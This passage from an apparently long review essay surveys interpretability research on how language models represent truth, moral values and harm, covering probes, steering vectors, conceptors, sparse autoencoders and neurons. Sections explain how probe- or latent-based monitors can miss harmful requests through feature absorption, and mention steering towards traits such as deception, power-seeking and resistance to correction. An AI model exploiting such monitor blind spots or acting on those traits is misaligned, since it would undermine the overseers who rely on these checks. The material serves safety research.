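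Bürger and colleagues proposed in the same year that truth occupies two dimensions. One direction, $t_G$, separates true from false statements of either kind, while the other, $t_P$, reverses under negation. In a simplified version, let $\tau$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let $p$ be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and let $t_G$ and $t_P$ be perpendicular. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

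$$h = \tau\,(g\,t_G + p\,k\,t_P)$$

where $g$ and $k$ are the strengths of the two components. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along $g\,t_G + k\,t_P$. On negated statements its score is $\tau(g^2-k^2)$, so it works if $g$ is larger than $k$ and gets everything backwards if $k$ is larger. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the $t_P$ part and leaves $t_G$.

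In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. In the stronger models, the type of probe made little difference. However, success only required an AUC above 0.5, the level of guessing.

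How well a truth probe handles negation depends on the layer as well as the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked false ones above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, the probes handled negation well.

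The strengths of Bürger and colleagues' two components change along with this. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth directions. Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 for their 8-billion-parameter models, and some of the failures they found might disappear a few layers later.

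The early reversal may occur because early layers register only that the city and country match, as they do in the false statement "Paris is not in France". By analogy, a monitor that read early layers in the hospital example might report an objection in "the patient did not object".

### Conjunction, counting and instructions

Conjunction looks easier than negation. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, and these did better than chance on conjunctions ("and") and disjunctions ("or") in every topic. Poulis and colleagues' probes also generalized well from single facts to conjunctions. But AUC is a weak test of whether a model has combined the parts correctly.

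A probe that only counts true parts can get an AUC of 1 on conjunctions and disjunctions separately without distinguishing "and" from "or". With two parts, a true conjunction scores 2 and a false one scores 0 or 1, while a true disjunction scores 1 or 2 and a false one scores 0. A better test would put both types in the same set. When only one part is true, the conjunction is false and the disjunction is true, but the probe gives both a score of 1. Bao and colleagues found weaker results for disjunctions than for conjunctions on three topics. This matters for the hospital's rule, which lets the doctor share the record if the patient didn't object or if there is an emergency.

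Poulis and colleagues also made the tasks harder in steps. One task was to determine whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, and even a probe trained on that task had an AUC of only 0.82. With two cities, the AUC was close to 1, perhaps because the model can check each city without counting. Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. A probe trained on the two-city task had an AUC of 0.57 on the five-city task.

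Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. For equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, correct and incorrect answers became separable only in later layers. Probes trained on equations with two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on equations with three. The researchers conclude that truth directions break down when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. But they didn't check whether the models could solve these problems, so a weak direction may just mean the model didn't know the answer. The harder statements were also longer, and the probes read only the last token.

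To apply the hospital's rule, a model must also first determine whether the person who objected is the patient. A direction that works well for single facts could therefore fail on the rule, although checking whether two people are the same may be easier for a model than counting cities.

Instructions also changed the truth directions. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions from these two formats were almost at right angles, whereas differently worded instructions gave closely aligned directions. Probes also generalized better with instructions. A probe trained on two-operation equations had a mean AUC of 0.96 on single facts, negations and conjunctions, but carried over only weakly without instructions.

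A nonsense prefix, "Green table running bright", also rotated the directions but did not improve generalisation. In David and Fomin's work on malicious prompts, by contrast, an irrelevant fact about the ocean helped about as much as a relevant instruction. In either case, a direction fitted while a model only reads about a rule may not be the right one when the model has to apply the rule.

### Moral dilemmas

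Rules often have exceptions because two values conflict. In the hospital's rule, the patient's survival overrides privacy. Reblitz-Richardson, whose probes for six moral foundations had overlapping directions, also studied conflicts between these foundations. A language model wrote 20 short dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

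If a dilemma combines its two foundations, its direction should lie close to the plane that contains the two foundations' directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this by projecting the dilemma direction, which has length 1, onto the plane and squaring the projection's length. For example, if the plane consists of the first two coordinates, the direction (0.3, 0.2, 0.93) has a score of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

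The average score in OLMo-2 1B was 0.118, which is 2.7 times the 0.044 for the plane of two foundations that are not in the dilemma. That plane is a better baseline than a random direction, which would score about 0.001, because all the moral directions share a component. The scores of 0.118 and 0.044 use each dilemma's best layer, which inflates them somewhat. Averaged over all layers, they were 0.091 and 0.039, a ratio of 2.3. The two foundations usually contributed about equally, and dilemmas that shared a foundation had more similar directions than those that did not.

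About 88% of each dilemma direction's squared length lies outside the plane. Using the directions of all six foundations instead of two barely reduced this share. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the remainder partly to the representation of conflict itself and partly to style, though the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The stylistic difference is that the dilemmas read like small stories, while the single-foundation sentences read like plain statements.

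Estimation error and differences between datasets could also account for much of the remainder. Each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 pairs of sentences in a space of 2,048 dimensions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, two care directions from different sets of sentences had a cosine of 0.19, so they shared only about 4% of their squared length. A score of 0.09 for dilemmas in the same model is not low by that standard. A researcher could measure how much of the remainder is specific to conflict by comparing dilemmas with stories of the same style that involve only one foundation.

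Reblitz-Richardson also concludes that the model represents moral tension rather than a resolved judgment. The probes can't show this, because they learned only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text. Testing how the model ranks care and authority would require pairs of dilemmas that differ in a single fact that changes which value should take priority.

### Adding several steering vectors

A developer may also want to promote several values at once. Research on combined steering mostly concerns writing style, tone, personality or topic. Some experiments include traits closer to values, such as power-seeking, but they don't test norms with conditions and exceptions.

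Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made an early attempt to steer several behaviours at once in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They merged the vectors for five behaviours in eight ways, including sums and averages, but only one behaviour, a preference for immediate rewards, still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. Adding each vector at a different layer worked better, but only two of the five behaviours responded about as strongly as they did to their own vector alone.

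Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 style traits, such as rhyme, sarcasm and a formal tone. The table shows the results of steering for two traits at once. A language model rated the texts from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how clearly they showed each trait. The loss is the drop in rating compared with steering for one trait alone.

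| Method | Trait loss, Qwen2.5-7B | Coherence, Qwen2.5-7B | Trait loss, Llama 3.1 8B | Coherence, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular vectors, summed | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of scaled vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

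Applying the vectors at different layers produced largely incoherent text. This seems to contradict van der Weij and colleagues, but Subbiah and colleagues applied each vector at its full individual strength, so two vectors pushed the model much harder than one. The summed vectors were also applied at full strength and gave similarly incoherent text, which suggests that total strength matters more than the choice of layers. The comparison isn't clean, because the first three methods are identical for traits whose best layers differ.

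Averaging the vectors instead makes each trait's push weaker. If four vectors are at right angles, their average pushes toward each trait only a quarter as strongly as that trait's vector would alone. With four traits, most methods produced no visible sign of the traits, or even produced their opposites.

### Interference and rotation

Adding two vectors that aren't perpendicular strengthens or weakens the push along each. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone in Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. If two vectors have length 1 and cosine $c$, their sum has a projection of $1+c$ on each, so concise and expert would each get 55% of the intended push, while casual and empathetic would each get 146%. The vectors also differed in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 for personality traits,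 so the longest could outweigh the others.

Their method, ORBIT, rotates the activation instead of adding to it. For each token, it finds the traits on which the activation has a negative projection and turns the activation towards them, giving more weight to those with the most negative projections. Suppose two traits lie along the first two coordinates and an activation is (−3, −4, 7). The rotation changes it to (3, 4, 7). The part in the plane of the two traits keeps its length of 5, and the third coordinate stays the same. In practice the researchers usually add a small further push, because rotation alone has little effect when the activation has only a small component in the plane.

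ORBIT usually beat simple vector addition, but improving every trait at once became harder as the number of traits grew. When Llama 3.2 3B was steered towards three personality traits at once, such as deception and empathy, ORBIT raised their average rating from 1.92 to 3.75 out of 10, while vector addition raised it to 2.33. A measure of balance, which is positive only if every trait improves, fell from 4.36 for one personality trait to 0.99 for three, and was only 0.02 for three conversational tones. Rotation may not fully explain ORBIT's advantage, because ORBIT acts at every layer and the added vectors act at only a few.

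### Giving each vector its own layer

In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) compared a merged vector with separate vectors at different fixed layers, on seven undesirable traits including power-seeking, resistance to correction and sycophancy. They tested two models and computed the vectors in two ways. The separate vectors steered more strongly in 11 of 14 comparisons on Llama but only 6 of 14 on Mistral, so separating the layers can help, but not reliably.

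The paper's own method, SYNC, chooses a layer for each trait's vector at every generation step. It picks the layer where recent activations have moved furthest towards that vector relative to the others. In an example with power-seeking and resistance to correction, the best layers for the two traits differed and kept changing as the model generated text. SYNC had the strongest effect in 21 of 28 comparisons. However, it also adds the average of all the vectors at every layer while the model processes the prompt, so the results don't isolate the benefit of choosing layers step by step.

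Steering a model harder towards both privacy and the patient's survival would not settle which should come first under the hospital's rule. Conditional steering could add the privacy vector normally and the survival vector in an emergency, but then the emergency detector would apply the exception, rather than the combination of vectors.

### Matrices with AND, OR and NOT

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, use matrices that come with logical operations. They collect activations from texts about a concept and find the main directions in which these activations extend. The matrix, called a conceptor, multiplies an activation's component along direction $j$ by

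$$\gamma_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\alpha^{-2}}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the average squared projection of the texts' activations on that direction, and $\alpha$ controls how much the conceptor lets through. Directions that the concept uses heavily keep nearly all their strength, while the others shrink. The operations on conceptors $C_A$ and $C_B$ are

$$\neg C_A = I - C_A, \qquad C_A \wedge C_B = (C_A^{-1}+C_B^{-1}-I)^{-1}$$

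and OR follows from these, since "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)". If both conceptors have the same main directions, with factors $a$ and $b$ along one of them, AND gives $ab/(a+b-ab)$. Factors of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.82, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.10, so AND keeps what both concepts use.

The researchers tested AND and "A but not B" on Gemma 2 2B with multiple-choice questions. Each question had one answer for both topics, one for each topic alone and one neutral answer. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, whose main directions overlap a lot, AND raised the probability of the answer about both from 0.29 to 0.34. "Abortion but not LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the answer about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. For political leaning and sentiment, which overlap little, AND raised the probability of the combined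 answer from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model didn't choose that answer more often. These shifts are modest, and they come from the best settings for each method. The researchers didn't test OR.

The operations also differ from the logic of a rule because they combine directions rather than facts about a case. Suppose objections lie along the first coordinate and emergencies along the second, and each conceptor keeps its own coordinate and removes the other. The doctor may share the record if there is no objection or there is an emergency. "Not objection" and "emergency" both keep only the second coordinate, so joining them with OR does too. A case with an objection and no emergency, (1, 0), then becomes (0, 0), the same as a case with neither. The doctor may share the record in the second case but not the first, and the combined conceptor has erased the only difference between them. The weighted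 sum $1-2o+4e$, applied to the original coordinates, gets both right.

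## Whether a value breaks down into a fixed set of features

To apply the hospital's rule, a model has to represent the patient's objection. It might have a single feature that covers all objections, or separate features for a signed form, a shake of the head and a complaint to the receptionist. Harm and honesty might also each have one feature or several. This matters to anyone who hopes to check a model's values by listing its features.

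In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal list of features as unique and complete, with atomic entries that cannot be divided into smaller ones. Some researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a large enough dictionary would produce this list.

### What the sparsity penalty rewards

In a common version, SAE training adjusts the dictionary directions $d_i$ and their strengths $f_i$ on each activation $h$ to reduce

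$$\mathcal{L}(h)=\Big\lVert h-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Neither term measures whether a latent matches a concept.

Suppose a model's activations have a 1 in the first coordinate for every harmful request and a 1 in the second for every request for malware. Malware requests are all harmful, so they lie at (1, 1), while other harmful requests lie at (1, 0). The obvious dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for harm and (0, 1) for malware. An alternative keeps (1, 0) but replaces the malware direction with (0.71, 0.71), which lies partly along the harm direction. The table gives the strengths of the two latents in each dictionary.

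| Request | Activation | Harm, obvious dictionary | Malware, obvious dictionary | Harm, alternative | Malware, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Other harmful | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the alternative represents a malware request with a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2. Training therefore favours it, even though its harm latent no longer fires on malware.

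Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another. Let $p$ be the share of texts with both features and $q$ the share with only the general one. If $\delta$ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption, the average total strength is

$$p\,(2-\delta)+q$$

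which falls as $\delta$ rises. With 5% malware requests and 20% other harmful ones, it drops from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets dictionary directions grow longer than 1, which many SAEs forbid, but the table shows that absorption still pays when their length is fixed.

The general latent can also disappear. If every harmful request in the training text asked for either malware or fraud, a malware latent and a fraud latent could each include the harm direction, leaving no need for a separate harm latent. This is an extreme case of feature splitting. A researcher who counted latents would find two kinds of harm and no general concept, even though the model represents harm with a single coordinate that a probe could easily read.

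Leask and colleagues show that the penalty can also favour combinations of unrelated features. A small SAE might describe coloured shapes with three latents for colours and three for shapes, so that two fire for a blue square. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one fires for a blue square. Similarly, a large dictionary might contain "fraud in a role-play" and "fraud in a direct question" instead of "fraud". Smith pointed out in the 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis that, at the extreme, a dictionary could have a latent for every example.

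### Gaps in a spelling feature

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words, which are easy to verify. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but latent 1085 fires on "short" instead. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, and this effect vanished when the researchers first removed the S component from the latent.

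To measure how often this happens, they trained a linear probe for each letter and found the latent or small set of latents that best detected the same letter. They collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of those latents fired. For each one, they estimated how much every active latent contributed to the right answer. They counted a case as absorption if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and its direction had a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

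The researchers think this measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent fires weakly. But it could also count cases that aren't absorption. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.025 is little evidence that a latent contains the letter direction. The general measure doesn't include the direct check of that component used in the "short" example.

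Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some they trained on Qwen and Llama models. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs, which have more latents, and in sparser ones, where fewer latents fire at once. The letter latents in sparser SAEs also tended to miss many words, though they were usually right when they fired, while those in less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but gave more false positives. None of the SAEs' letter latents performed as well as the linear probes.

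### What a harm latent could miss

If a latent labelled "harmful request" behaved like the S latent, a monitor that relied on it would miss malware requests whenever a narrower malware latent fired in its place. Researchers couldn't tell this from the label, because they often label a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, and those texts don't include the missed requests. They might also wrongly conclude from an experiment that the model's refusal of a malware request didn't depend on harm, since switching off the harm latent would have no effect if it was already off.

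The gaps would probably be in familiar kinds of harm, because absorption requires a narrower latent that activates in place of the general one. A new kind of harm with no latent of its own might still activate the general latent. Steering with the general latent could also work better than using it for detection. In the malware example, its direction is still (1, 0), so adding it would push an activation towards harm.

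All of this is inferred from spelling, the only concept for which Chanin and colleagues measured absorption. The proof applies to any strict hierarchy, but moral categories are rarely that strict. For instance, some requests for malware come from security teams testing their own systems. In a simulation where the narrow feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired at a strength of 0.67, instead of 1, when both were present. With the general feature varying in strength, its latent fired at only 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and not at all when the general feature fell to 0.75. So a monitor with a high threshold could miss cases even if absorption were incomplete.

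The spelling rates are a poor guide to how often absorption would happen with harm. Every word starts with some letter, and many common words have their own latents, so spelling offers many opportunities for absorption. Harm is rarer and has fewer obvious subdivisions. Joad and colleagues' specialised refusal latents could have absorbed part of the shared ones, but their comparison of lists didn't test for this.

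Researchers could run the same test on requests labelled by kind of harm, but the results would be harder to interpret because the test uses a probe to decide when a latent should have fired. Researchers can check a spelling probe against a dictionary, but safety probes are harder to verify. Wang and colleagues' safety probes were almost perfect on familiar collections and still missed most harmful requests in new ones.

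### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs only divide up the features in smaller ones or also contain new features. They used eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Their method, called stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the latent probably duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. For example, if the smaller SAE already reconstructs (3, 0) correctly, a second latent that contributes (3, 0) makes the total (6, 0), so the error rises.

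Latents with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fires, the smallest SAE's error rises 0.59 above its usual level, and the second-smallest SAE's error rises 0.29.

The smallest dictionary is unsurprisingly incomplete, since it has no more latents than the layer has dimensions. It is unclear whether a large enough dictionary would be complete. The average error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 across the full range of dictionary sizes, but the last doubling reduced it only from 1.21 to 1.14. Few features may remain to be found, or the rest may be too rare to affect the average much. A rare feature could still matter for safety. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

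A second SAE was trained on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first to test whether latents can be broken down further. This "meta-SAE" represented each latent as a combination of about four of the meta-SAE's 2,304 latents. The Albert Einstein latent broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it chose the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

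The parts explain only about 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. Some of the overlap may also reflect similar meaning, since Einstein's direction could be close to those of other scientists even if the model doesn't build "Einstein" from "scientist". The capital E is harder to explain this way, and it looks a lot like the absorption of "starts with S" into "short". Chanin and colleagues hope that extensions of meta-SAEs could help undo absorption.

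The parts may not be atomic either, because they depend on the meta-SAE's size and sparsity. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. A developer who wants to block all harmful requests might prefer a small dictionary with a broad harm latent, while someone investigating fraud might need a larger one. Neither dictionary would establish how many features harm has.

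### Values without a feature

Smith argues that even a perfect dictionary could leave out some of what a model knows or aims at. Much work on SAEs assumes that nearly all features are directions and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If both assumptions were true, a long enough catalogue of directions would fully describe the model, and a developer could check its safety by reading the catalogue.

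Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. "Dog", for example, might be one concept or a combination of breeds. A direction could also have a function that makes sense only within the network's computation, like a variable that counts repetitions in a computer program. Looking at the texts that activate such a direction wouldn't reveal its function.

Smith's main objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if one of its parts stands for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell can stand for a price. It represents something tacitly if its behaviour as a whole reflects that thing but no particular part stands for it. A chess program might prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible replies. The preference is explicit once the program has chosen,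 but the reasons for it may not be stored anywhere.

A model could be honest in the same way. It might have learned to check dates, resist flattery and admit when it can't read a file, with each habit depending on different parts of the network. The model would tend to tell the truth without having an honesty feature. Deception could also come from several habits, so a catalogue with no deception feature wouldn't prove that a model never deceives.

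The chess example is weaker evidence about language models, because a chess program's search runs outside its neural network. Smith doesn't expect to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights and uses the example to show that tacit representation is possible. Refusal shows that some dispositions do depend on a direction that researchers can find and change. But finding the direction that controls a decision may not explain the reasons for it, as with the verdict direction in the lethal-dose example.

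In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith gives most weight to a regress argument. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still need to explain how the model recognises when to activate that feature. This is a good reason not to treat a catalogue of features as an explanation of how a model works, but it doesn't show that the catalogue would omit any particular value. Smith thinks the claim that networks mainly compute with directions is more defensible if those directions needn't have human meanings, but still doubts it. Smith also accepts that SAEs are useful for exploration.

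*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports experiments that also challenge the link between directions and concepts. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, whereas a direction that stood for one concept should produce more of the same thing as the strength increases. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. These results show that a vector's meaning can change with strength, which is a reason to test a caution vector at every strength a developer plans to use. They don't show that ordinary steering vectors behave this way, because Hewitt searched specifically for vectors that did.

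### Features of the model or of the text

An SAE is trained only on a model's activations, which reflect the input text as well as what the model has learned. Suppose an untrained network gives every word a random vector. "Poison" has the same vector each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires reliably on the word and has a sensible label. That latent would reflect a pattern in the text, since the network has learned nothing about poison.

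The same is true of more complicated patterns. If a text contains a few topics out of many, and a random layer turns each topic into a random direction, the activations will be sums of a few directions. SAEs are designed to find this structure and would find it whether or not later layers used it. Some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but we often can't tell how many from the usual SAE summary scores.

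Absorption also depends on the training text, because $p$ and $q$ in the formula for the average strength are the shares of texts that contain each combination of features. Two SAEs for the same model could therefore divide up harm differently if one was trained on cybersecurity forums and the other on novels.

One remedy is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model, as Reblitz-Richardson did for moral foundations. Another is to change a latent and measure the effect on the output, as Chanin and colleagues did with spelling. Activations alone can show that a model represents harmful and harmless texts differently, but not that it processes that difference as a single unit.

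### Reading neurons directly

Researchers could avoid choosing a dictionary if the network's own neurons were readable. Neurons are the internal units of the MLP, a block in each layer of a language model that processes each token separately. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the activation. A neuron therefore resembles a latent, except that its vector comes from training the model rather than an SAE.

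Researchers had largely stopped trying to interpret networks one neuron at a time because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. SAEs were an attempt to separate these features.

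In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata retrained an early image model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons, improving the architecture but keeping the size and training data the same. In the retrained model, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

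Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally, because it depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata's explanation for many apparently mixed neurons is that they grew gradually. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The connection is clear to someone who watched the neuron change during training, but a developer who saw only its final responses might find them arbitrary.

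Other work supports parts of this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE latents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the expert blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token in these blocks, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, another model also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the passages used for comparison were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a closely related subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several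 unrelated roles.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. This makes the neuron look much less arbitrary, although its output alone doesn't show which John the text is about.

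### Replies to the work on neurons

In the most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

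This doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. It does mean that someone explaining a single token in the largest Gemma model might have to consider hundreds of thousands of readable parts. It also suggests that the figure from Tigges and colleagues depends on what they counted. They left untouched a block that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%.

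testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the neuron results but returns to an original aim of the field, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has yet seen. This is a real concern for neuron descriptions based on existing text. A description that predicts firing in ordinary documents could fail in a long conversation like the one about chakras.

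*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Linsefors expects models to compress features into overlapping directions in the activations passed between layers, where there is more need to save space, but not in the neurons, where overlap would cause too much noise. If so, neurons could be readable while SAEs or probes remained useful between layers. The refusal and truth directions that researchers steer are mostly in the activations between layers, so finding no overlap in the neurons wouldn't by itself show that these directions are free of it.

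### What readable neurons would mean for values

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, there may be no fixed number of features for harm. When Cammarata trained image models of different sizes, a small model might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had neurons for many kinds of car. Similarly, a small language model might have one broad neuron for threats, while a larger one had separate neurons for blackmail, stalking and threats of violence. Each model would then have a definite list of features that didn't depend on an analyst's penalty, but the list would differ between models.

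Clean neurons are also compatible with Smith's argument about tacit representation. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. Honesty could be spread out in the same way. Every neuron might have a clear label, such as "date in the future" or "user sounds confident", without any being labelled "honesty". A researcher would have to work out how the neurons combine to produce honest answers.

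*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about values by testing neurons on safety tasks. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons from descriptions of what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, just as individual letter latents did worse than trained probes on spelling. Models may represent harm across more neurons than Shone and Dunlap selected, or the descriptions may have led them to the wrong neurons.

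Anthropic's interpretability team now gives a full inventory of features lower priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes looking for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents and models' growing use of unwritten reasoning, so the change isn't evidence that a full inventory is impossible. A monitor for one kind of deception can be useful without a full inventory, provided that researchers test it on the cases it is meant to catch.
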